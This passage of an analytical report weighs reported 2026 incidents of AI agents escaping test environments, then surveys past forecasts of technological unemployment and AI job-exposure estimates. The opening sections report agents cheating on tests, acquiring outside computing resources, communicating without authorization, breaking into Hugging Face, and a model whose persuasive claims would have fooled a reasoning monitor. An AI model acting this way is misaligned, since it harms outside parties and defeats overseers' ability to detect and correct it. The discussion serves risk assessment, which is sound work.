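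The two people have accepted the same evidence and reasoned correctly, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 9 percentage points to 22. The evidence tripled both people's odds, so the first person's are still 11 times the second's. The incidents can therefore justify more concern from both people without bringing them closer to agreement.

People can also disagree about the ratio. The table gives the revised probability for several values.

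| If the danger is real, the incidents are | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Equally likely | 1% | 10% |
| Three times as likely | 2.9% | 25% |
| Ten times as likely | 9.2% | 53% |

A skeptic could reasonably choose a ratio near one. AI systems have exploited flaws in their tests for years, and OpenAI recalls a game-playing agent from a decade ago that circled a racecourse collecting the same targets and never finished the race. If AI trained this way cheats whether or not it will become dangerous, more cheating is little evidence about the danger. Someone impressed by how quickly the response ended the attack on Hugging Face might even choose a ratio below one, since a catastrophe requires such responses to fail. A ratio of three or more makes sense for someone who thought AI agents would rarely cooperate without permission or knowingly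 attack outsiders unless something was badly wrong with how companies train them.

The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration in effect set a ratio of about ten for a finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's agents did acquire outside computing resources, but they didn't avoid shutdown, so by the skeptics' standard the incidents should shift forecasts less than that finding would.

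The five incidents amount to little more than one or two independent pieces of evidence, because all of them came from hacking tests at two companies and four involved the same partner's exercises. Applying the ratio of three separately to each incident would therefore be a mistake. It would multiply the odds by 243 and raise someone's probability of catastrophe from 1% to 71%.

Forecasters can also count the incidents twice by updating an estimate that already reflects them. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September, when the incidents were already public, and may have taken them into account. The expert panel made its forecasts in May and June, before the disclosures, so a reader who accepts a ratio of three would raise the panel's 5% for a catastrophe by 2050, given rapid progress, to about 14%.

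### Warning signs or ordinary security failures

Ordinary security failures could explain many of the facts. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behavior. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

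The companies have also made corrections. OpenAI has tightened isolation and is spending more on monitoring. In Anthropic's recreated tests, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

Other facts suggest a growing danger. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Better isolation also wouldn't have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers there deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took unauthorized actions online.

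Detection was also slow. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic discovered a January intrusion in August, after its first search missed it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that it was in a simulation were persuasive.

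Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked once they could. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The two explanations lead to different forecasts only if one problem proves much harder to fix. The 2026 incidents will look like early mistakes if intrusions become rarer and smaller as models grow more capable. But if agents start breaking out of well-isolated systems, hiding from investigators or surviving attempts to shut them down, even people who began with a 1% estimate of catastrophe will have reason to raise it substantially.

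## How earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment turned out

Forecasts of mass unemployment, unlike forecasts of human extinction, have a long track record. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods, and *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), on the blog Conversable Economist, points to later alarms in 1927 and 1964. Most of these forecasts' deadlines have passed, and machines haven't caused lasting mass unemployment in any rich country. People who doubt Amodei's forecast rely heavily on that record.

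### Keynes and the automation scare of the 1960s

In 1930, as the Great Depression spread, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. But he called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

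With four years to go, Keynes's forecast for 2030 looks right about income but wrong about working hours. Average incomes in Britain and the United States are roughly four to six times what they were in 1930, but most full-time employees still work 35 hours a week or more. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes the long hours to inequality, since working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the later gains in productivity. People also kept finding new things to want, and demand for work stayed higher than Keynes expected.

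The next big alarm in the United States followed several years of unemployment above 5%. In February 1962 a reporter told President John F. Kennedy that, by the Labor Department's estimate, machines replaced about 1.8 million workers a year. In *The President's News Conference* (1962), Kennedy called maintaining full employment despite automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties", but said a growing economy could absorb those workers. He wanted 25,000 new jobs a week for displaced workers and new entrants combined, but 1.8 million a year is about 35,000 a week for displaced workers alone.

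In March 1964 a group of activists and academics sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor. It cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960, unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5%, and discouraged people leaving the labor force. The committee expected private employers to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if automation spread through services. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

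Private employers added more than nine million jobs over the next five years. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress set up in 1964, had already explained why the committee was wrong. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". By the commission's reckoning, unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labor force, after allowing for shorter working hours. Output grew by 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, about 0.4 percentage points too slowly to keep unemployment steady. It then grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

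This is good evidence against the committee's prediction, because unemployment fell during the surge in productivity that had alarmed it. Tax cuts and the Vietnam War helped by raising demand. The commission's own forecast was less accurate. It projected that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, assuming good policy would hold unemployment to 3%. About 86 million had jobs that year, but unemployment was 8.5% after an oil shock and a deep recession.

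The commission rejected the prediction of mass joblessness, but it still recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people whom private employers wouldn't hire. The two groups disagreed much more about whether mass joblessness was coming than about whether to protect people against it.

### From microchips to radiologists

In March 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978), a documentary about the microprocessor, the chip that made small, cheap computers possible. Its listing warned that the chip would "cost millions of jobs" and that nobody was talking about it, though many people soon were. *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada* (Zeman, 1979) collected British forecasts from the University of Warwick, the computer specialists Barron and Curnow, the trade unionists Jenkins and Sherman, and the academic Tom Stonier. These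 forecasts included numbers and dates, which most such warnings lacked. The figures for actual unemployment come from FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast for Britain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| University of Warwick | 10% unemployment by 1982 | 10.8% in 1983, the first year in the series |
| Barron and Curnow | 16% unemployment by 1990 | 6.8% |
| Jenkins and Sherman | 25% unemployment by 1990 | 6.8% |
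| Stonier | At most 10% of the population in work within 30 years | About 47% in 2009 |

The Warwick forecast was close, but chips probably weren't the main cause of the unemployment. Britain had a severe recession in the early 1980s, when high interest rates and a strong pound closed many factories. Unemployment then fell as computers spread. A scoring rule would give the Warwick researchers credit for the number, though it is weak evidence that they understood how computers affect jobs. The same problem will arise if a recession pushes US unemployment above 10% before Amodei's deadline.

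According to Harman's *Is a Machine After Your Job?*, the government's policy advisers replied in 1978 that the gloomier estimates, of three to five million unemployed, "underestimated the new markets" that microelectronics would create. The advisers were broadly right in the long run. ONS's *Unemployment* (2026) puts the British rate at 4.6% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five decades later.

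In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted in *The End of Work* that information technology would make much human labor unnecessary. In a magazine article that year, preserved by Elon University, he wrote that as many as 90 million of America's 124 million jobs were "potentially vulnerable" to automation. About 137 million Americans had jobs in 2000, and more than 160 million have them now. No later employment figures could strictly disprove Rifkin's claim, though, because he gave no date for the 90 million and a job can be vulnerable for decades without disappearing.

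Rifkin also listed occupations headed for "virtual extinction". He was right about telephone operators, of whom only a few thousand remain in the United States, but wrong so far about librarians and salesclerks.

*Labor in the Age of Automation* (Aliende and Franco, 2025) reviewed the most-cited research on Rifkin's thesis. Of the 11 papers examined in detail, most disagreed with the thesis and three largely agreed. One of those three, in which Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, had received more than half of all the citations in the review, so citation counts are a poor guide to what the evidence supports.

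In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower prediction: AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so people should stop training them. AI now matches radiologists at some image-reading tasks, so his technical prediction has held up better than his career advice. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that American radiologists are still in great demand and earn more than $500,000 a year on average. Reading scans is only part of their work, and hospitals can order more scans when each one takes less time to read.

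In the same year, the AI expert Ethan Mollick bet the economist Rob Seamans that robots would take half of warehouse jobs within ten years, leaving about 450,000. Robots did spread through warehouses, but online shopping also grew, and by R Street's count the industry now employs about 1.8 million people. The prediction is one of the clearest failures on record because both men agreed on the measure and the deadline in advance.

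In 2020 the World Economic Forum estimated that by 2025 machines might displace 85 million jobs across 26 economies and that 97 million new ones might appear, a net gain of 12 million. People often repeat the first figure without the second. Nobody can say whether either was right, because no statistical office counts the jobs that machines displace.

Gross job losses look alarming even when total employment is growing. FEE, a libertarian think tank, counted 14 million American jobs lost and 15.5 million created in the years after 1991, when Rifkin was writing. A forecast of job losses therefore means little without a forecast of job creation over the same period.

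### Why total employment held up

Many economists think people who predict mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to do, a mistake known as the lump-of-labor fallacy. In *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses today's forecasters of this mistake. The firm has invested billions in AI and would benefit if the public stopped worrying, but the history it relies on is real.

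When a machine makes a product cheaper, people may buy more of it. Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a day, and a new tool lets each of them make two. The factory needs 125 workers if the lower price raises sales to 250 chairs, but only 60 if sales rise to 120. American farming followed the second pattern. According to George, mechanization eliminated jobs equal to about a third of US employment while farm output nearly tripled. Customers who spent less on food could spend more on other things, and the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals.

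Automating part of a job can also make the rest of it more valuable. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic in seconds, so one person can analyze far more of a company's finances, and companies ask for more analysis. George counts about a million bookkeeping jobs lost and 1.5 million financial analyst jobs gained.

Bank tellers are the usual example. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average American branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by over 40%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services. The total number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, even though banks installed about 400,000 cash machines.

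The bank teller example is weaker than it sounds. If tellers per branch fell by a third and the number of branches rose by 40%, there were slightly fewer tellers overall. The growth in teller jobs since 1980 was also much slower than population growth. And banks opened branches partly because lawmakers had relaxed the limits on where they could open them.

After 2010, customers began using their phones for banking, and banks closed branches. By 2023, only about 350,000 tellers remained. Cash machines had taken over one task inside the branch, while phones gave people less reason to visit it. Rifkin's prediction about tellers would have looked wrong in 2010, but by 2023 it looked much more accurate.

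New occupations replaced many of those that disappeared. *New Frontiers* (2024), by the MIT economist David Autor and three co-authors, compared census lists of job titles and estimated that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Some of the new titles only describe specialized versions of older work, so the figure probably exaggerates the change. Before 1980, many of the new jobs were middle-paid factory and office jobs, but later ones tended to be either well-paid professional work or low-paid services.

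The 60% of jobs in new occupations took 78 years to build up, an average of about 0.8% of all jobs a year. Suppose entry-level white-collar jobs are 12% of all jobs, a figure invented for illustration. If AI eliminated half of them over five years, as in the slower version of Amodei's forecast, the loss would be 1.2% of all jobs a year, about one and a half times as fast as jobs in new occupations built up. If it took one year, the loss would be 6% of all jobs, nearly eight times as fast. The economy also has to create jobs for a growing population and for people displaced in other ways, so even the slower version would be a strain, and the faster one has no precedent in this record.

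### The people who lost

Many of the workers whom machines replaced fared badly even though employment in the whole economy held steady. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers around 1820 and only about 40,000 by 1850. Their weekly earnings had already fallen by more than half between 1805 and 1820. Power looms contributed to this fall, as did overcrowding in a trade that was easy to learn, and the looms then ended any hope of recovery. Many weavers kept working for less and less, so an unemployment rate would not have shown most of the harm.

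Workers in other trades also gained little for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wars and rapid population growth helped hold wages down, and wages later caught up, but sixty years is longer than most working lives. The economist David Ricardo, who had once believed that machinery benefited everyone, concluded in 1821 that it was "often very injurious" to workers.

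The best modern evidence concerns telephone operators. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women around 1920. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. Cities switched at different times, so James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

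"Answering the Call of Automation" studied AT&T's replacement of telephone operators with mechanical switching. It found that the change eliminated most operators' jobs but didn't reduce employment among the young women who entered the labor market afterward, who found other work, such as secretarial or restaurant jobs. But ten years later, women who were already operators when the change came were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. A policymaker who looked only at total employment would have missed the harm to these women.

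Some losses fall on whole regions or communities. Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, noted in his introduction to the 1966 report that coal-mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and he called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope". Farm machines pushed many Black workers off the land and into cities, where automation was reducing the factory jobs open to them. The commission compared the labor market to a line in which employers hire from the front, and discrimination and poor schooling had put many of these workers at the back. Strong demand helps people at the back only if it lasts long enough to reach them.

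### Whether AI is different

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how likely an event is, and then sees it fail to happen n times, should put the chance that it happens next time at 1 ÷ (n + 2). If the alarms of the 1930s, 1960s, 1970s, 1990s and 2010s count as five failures, the rule gives the next one a one in seven chance of being right.

However, the last four alarms were mostly about computers and could count as one long episode. That would leave two failures and a 25% chance that the next alarm proves right. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the rule assumes that AI resembles the earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute. But a handful of false alarms isn't enough to make it very unlikely that the next one will prove right.

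The record may also look more reassuring than it was, because writers who collect failed predictions usually want to show that today's worries are foolish. Their lists tend to include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and leave out Rifkin's about telephone operators.

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief saw the weakness of arguing from past success. Reviewing the commission's report for The New York Review of Books, he imagined a similar commission for horses in 1907. Its staff would have found that the number of horses and their consumption of oats had risen for decades, and would have projected further growth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, despite railroads and the telegraph. After cars, trucks and tractors arrived, the number fell to about three million by 1960.

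The example also shows that even if there will always be more work to do, as the lump-of-labor argument holds, people won't necessarily be the ones to do it. Demand for transport grew enormously after 1907, but engines did the extra work.

In 1983, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief predicted that the human role in production would shrink as that of horses had, though he did not expect human work to end soon. Three years later, he and Faye Duchin concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly, according to Schweitzer Online's description of their book. US unemployment in 2000 was 4%. Unlike horses, people can learn new occupations, vote and own property. Leontief joked that horses would have prospered long after losing their jobs if they had owned stocks and bonds. He saw the main issue as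 how a country divides its income between workers and owners.

Earlier machines replaced some human abilities, such as strength or arithmetic, and left people to do everything else. AI would differ if it could do nearly all the remaining tasks, including new ones, for less than it costs a person to live. Lichtenberg notes that Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, told The New York Times that labor would then become "optional for the economy".

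Some economists reply that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it is most valuable. They are right, but that work might not pay a living wage. Horses could still pull carts in 1950, but in most places the work no longer paid for their feed.

AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies did. The 1966 commission estimated that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and another five to have a large economic effect. Workers could retire or retrain in that time, and young people could choose other careers. AI companies can release an improved system to millions of existing users the day it is ready, although employers may still take years to reorganize around it.

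With each new technology, people have said that this one was different. In the 1960s the economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines had moved beyond farms and factories and were taking over the "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" of office workers, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). In 1979 Zeman conceded that earlier alarmists had been wrong about computers but reported that chips were spreading seven to ten times faster than any previous technology. Rifkin granted that past inventions had created more jobs than they destroyed but argued that the latest ones would not, according to a New York Times article quoted by Elon University.

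The failure of earlier predictions is a good reason to ignore an unsupported claim that AI is different, but it doesn't refute a claim that identifies a specific difference. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution repeated the Secretary of Labor's claim that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. No machine at the time could read an ordinary letter and write a sensible reply. The committee's prediction failed largely because the claim about machines' skills was false, but that claim is now true for office work.

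A prediction of mass unemployment from AI would depend on the claim that AI can do whole jobs, not only separate tasks, and the evidence on that is changing quickly. Lichtenberg reports that as of March 2026 the best AI systems could complete only 2.5% of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Robots remain much further behind at physical work, which leaves many occupations that displaced office workers could enter, though often for lower pay. New occupations will also appear, as they did after 1940, but they will support employment as they did then only if AI can't learn them as quickly and cheaply as people can.

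## Estimates built from the tasks AI can do

To estimate how much of people's work AI could do, economists list the tasks in each occupation, rate whether a machine could do each one, and add up the results across the workforce. The total is an exposure estimate, which news reports often present as the number of jobs that will disappear.

The way economists add up the ratings can greatly change the estimate. Suppose an economy has three occupations of 100 workers each, and a machine could do 80% of the tasks in the first, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. One economist could correctly report that the machine can do 50% of all work, another that 33% of workers are in occupations where it can do at least 70% of the tasks, and a third that 100% are in occupations where it can do at least 10%.

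### Where the 47% came from

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gives the best-known estimate, that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne used descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Labor Department database. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled the 70 occupations they were most confident about, giving an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

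To score the rest, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET measures of things that were hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to predict the labels from those nine measures. It gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. They called any occupation above 70% high risk, and these occupations employed 47% of American workers.

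They checked the classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and testing it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times with different halves. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, the classifier ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. It had therefore learned to imitate the researchers' judgment fairly well, but the check couldn't show whether that judgment was right.

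The classifier's estimates also contradicted some of the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that the researchers had labeled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne expected some labels to be wrong and wanted the classifier to correct them, but the original label for restaurant servers looks more sensible than the model's estimate.

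The 70% cut-off is another weakness, because the 47% includes every worker in an occupation with a probability of 71% and none in an occupation at 69%. If ten occupations of equal size each had a 75% chance of being automatable, all ten would count as high risk, although on average only seven or eight would be automatable.

Frey and Osborne were more careful than many who quoted them. They described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They didn't estimate whether machines would be cheaper than workers or how many new jobs would appear.

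### How the OECD got 9%

People with the same job title often do different tasks. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that Frey and Osborne had overstated the risk of automation by ignoring this. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, for example, but only 24% of these clerks work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of these salespeople work with neither.

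Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation varied with those tasks and with other characteristics, such as education, and then calculated a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or more. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. A later OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini found 14% across countries and 10% for the United States, according to Hyee.

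The drop from 47% to 9% is less reassuring than it looks. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistakes in the original labels affect both figures. Statistical models like theirs also tend to produce less extreme numbers than the data they are fitted to. Suppose half of all workers have a 95% probability of automation and half have 5%. A model that can only partly tell the two groups apart might give the first 65% and the second 35%. The average stays at 50%, but the share of workers above the 70% cut-off falls from half to zero. So part of the drop reflects real differences between workers, and part probably comes from applying the same cut-off to less extreme numbers.

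Accounting for cost can lower the estimates further. *How many jobs will AI eliminate?* (Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin, 2025) cites a study in which MIT economists examined computer vision, the technology that lets machines interpret images. They found that about 36% of US private-sector jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, but automation would have made financial sense for only 8%.

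### What happened to the jobs at risk

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) compared the estimates behind the 14% figure with changes in employment between 2012 and 2019, covering 38 occupations in 21 countries. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the less risky half.

So the ranking of occupations contained useful information. The few occupations that shrank, such as clerical support and printing work, were nearly all in the riskier half. But the ranking was a poor guide to some occupations. Food preparation assistants faced the highest risk, yet their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except computing professionals. Countries with more jobs at risk also didn't have slower employment growth. The OECD suggests that automation may have raised productivity, lowered prices and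 increased demand.

The comparison doesn't prove that automation caused the slower growth in risky occupations. Trade and rising education levels could have had a similar effect.

In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known writers had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all occupations. The table compares job growth in some of them with the bureau's projections for the same decade.

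| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +14% | +30% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

Even where jobs disappeared, AI often wasn't the main reason. The bureau's researchers attributed most of the decline in telemarketing to do-not-call lists and caller ID. The bureau's projection for the whole group of occupations, 7.8%, was almost exactly right, but its projections for several declining occupations were far too optimistic. Forecasters who doubt the exposure estimates therefore can't rely on official projections to show which occupations are safe.

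Handel treats the 47% as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years, which Frey and Osborne never predicted. But Handel is right that such a fall would be extraordinary. It would require a typical occupation to shrink by more than a quarter every decade, and only 9% of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank that fast over the next two decades. Nearly all of this evidence predates 2020, so it can't show how today's AI will affect translators or customer service staff.

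Economists have also used task lists to estimate how many jobs employers could move abroad. In 2009 Alan Blinder read the O*NET descriptions, scored each occupation by how easily it could move, and estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were or would become offshorable within a decade or two. Blinder admitted that the scores were subjective. But Frey and Osborne explain that relying only on O*NET's standard measures had problems too, since earlier rankings that did so put lawyers and judges among the easiest workers to replace with people abroad and telephone operators among the hardest.

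When the economist Adam Ozimek checked Blinder's list in 2019, 15 of the 26 occupations rated most offshorable had gained jobs. Employers did move a lot of programming abroad, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers this the main reason American programming jobs declined. They also moved customer service work abroad, but the number of customer service representatives in the United States grew by almost a third.

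The totals have been much more misleading than the rankings. The OECD's scores were, on average, a fairly good guide to which kinds of work would grow slowly, but anyone who expected 47% of jobs to vanish, or even 14%, would have been badly wrong. Candelon and colleagues count a gain of 17 million US jobs in the decade after Frey and Osborne's report.

The timing is harder to judge, because Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" doesn't end until 2033 and they never said when employers would use the technology. Such a vague timeline gives a government little help in deciding when to act.

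### Estimates for generative AI

A ranking can also become outdated when the technology changes. In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought creative and social skills would protect jobs for decades, and expected transport, warehouse and office support workers to be among the first that machines replaced. AI systems now write, draw and hold conversations well, while robots still struggle with much ordinary physical work.

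In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and other institutions had human raters and GPT-4 judge which of thousands of work tasks were exposed to AI. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Well-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the highest risk in low-wage ones.

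Here are the main US estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% | Workers in occupations with more than a 70% chance of being automatable |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9% | Workers whose own tasks and characteristics imply at least a 70% chance |
| MIT economists | 36% | Private-sector jobs with at least one task that computer vision could do |
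| MIT economists | 8% | Private-sector jobs where automating with computer vision would make financial sense |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 80% | Workers in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed to language models |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 19% | Workers in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed |

None of these estimates is a forecast of job losses. Candelon and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much more people would buy of a service such as legal work if AI made it far cheaper, so the number of jobs could rise or fall.

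Early tests suggest that exposure alone is a poor predictor of job loss. The R Street Institute quotes a report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which found that between 2019 and 2024 exposure to AI "does not map mechanically onto job loss". R Street also quotes the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages were growing faster in the 100 or so most exposed occupations than in other occupations. R Street favors light regulation and chose results that support its case. The Chicago data also stop before AI agents could do much work on their own.

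Later evidence is less comforting. Zhao (2026), a Chinese-language news article, describes an October Goldman Sachs analysis of AI use in service industries. Industries that had adopted more AI had higher unemployment, and the link was statistically significant. They also had slightly slower job growth, but that could be due to chance. Only 23% of US establishments used AI in any of their regular work, so most of its effect on jobs, whatever it turns out to be, is probably still to come.

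*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's Sarah Dong has since pointed to weak job markets in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Exposure studies tend to rank this kind of work as highly exposed to AI, so their rankings may again prove more useful than their totals.

### From work hours to unemployment

Goldman Sachs is unusual in using exposure to forecast unemployment. In January 2026, its economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of US work hours. They expected it to displace 6–7% of jobs and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points, or one million people, at the peak (reported in Edwards 2026, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*).

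Briggs and Dong got from 25% to 6–7% by applying the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses to AI. They assumed that AI would eventually raise labor productivity by 15%. If output stayed the same, employers would then need 13% fewer workers (1 − 1/1.15). But when technology made workers more productive in the past, output usually grew too, so fewer people lost their jobs than this calculation would suggest. The 6–7% estimate will be too low if AI replaces workers more completely than earlier technologies did.

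The step from 6–7% to 0.6 points depends on time. If 100 people lose their jobs every year and each takes six months to find another, about 50 of them are out of work at any moment. In general:

extra unemployment = yearly inflow × average years out of work

California Insider reports that Goldman's earlier forecasts spread the losses over 10 to 15 years. If employers displace 6.5% of workers over ten years, 0.65% lose their jobs each year. A 0.6-point rise in unemployment then implies that each displaced worker spends about 11 months out of work. Goldman's model is more complicated, but this simple version gives the same result.

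If the same 6.5% lost their jobs over two years instead of ten, the inflow would be 3.25% a year. Multiplying that by 0.92 years gives a rise of 3 percentage points, five times as large as over ten years. The formula slightly overstates the peak if some people find work quickly and others take years, because the layoffs would end before unemployment had levelled off. Under a standard assumption about how long people take to find work, the peak would be about 2.6 points, still more than four times Goldman's figure.

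People would probably also take longer to find work if so many were looking at once. If each search took 18 months, the same two-year displacement would raise unemployment by 4.9 points. There are already signs of longer searches. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over worst affected. An extra five weeks would add only 0.06 points to unemployment if the job losses were spread over ten years, but 0.3 points if they were spread over two.

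The speed of job losses also explains much of the gap between Goldman's forecast and Amodei's. Assume again that entry-level white-collar jobs are 12% of all jobs. Losing half of them would displace 6% of workers, slightly fewer than Goldman expected in January. If those losses came within one year and each person was out of work for 11 months, unemployment would rise from just under 5% to about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. If they were spread over five years, unemployment would reach only about 6%. Unemployment would therefore reach Amodei's 10–20% only if jobs disappeared very rapidly, people stayed out of work much longer, or losses extended well beyond entry-level office jobs.

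### Why Goldman now says one worker in eleven

In June 2026, Briggs raised Goldman's displacement estimate to about 9% of workers, or 15 million people over ten years. Briggs repeated the figure in an October note, this time as an upper limit, and added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. The bank still assumed a 15% rise in productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), so it hadn't become more pessimistic about what AI could do.

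The estimate rose because Briggs now counts people leaving their jobs instead of people who are unemployed, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Unemployment figures understate displacement because some people find new work quickly and others stop looking. In the past, each 1% gain in productivity from technology raised job destruction by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over about two years. Multiplying by 15 gives 7.5% to 9%, so one in eleven is the top of the range.

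The wording changed too. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs said workers would be "reallocated to new positions". The October note called them displaced, though both descriptions can be accurate.

The table shows what the simple formula gives for both of Goldman's estimates.

| Workers displaced | Period | Average time out of work | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
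| 6.5% | 10 years | 11 months | 0.6 points |
| 6.5% | 2 years | 11 months | 3.0 points |
| 6.5% | 2 years | 18 months | 4.9 points |
| 9% | 10 years | 11 months | 0.8 points |
| 9% | 2 years | 11 months | 4.1 points |
| 9% | 2 years | 18 months | 6.8 points |

The fourth row matches the forecast from Briggs, who expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point at its peak if the job losses are spread over ten years and most people find work within a year. In the last row, unemployment would pass 11%, which is within Amodei's range even though the row uses Goldman's number of displaced workers.

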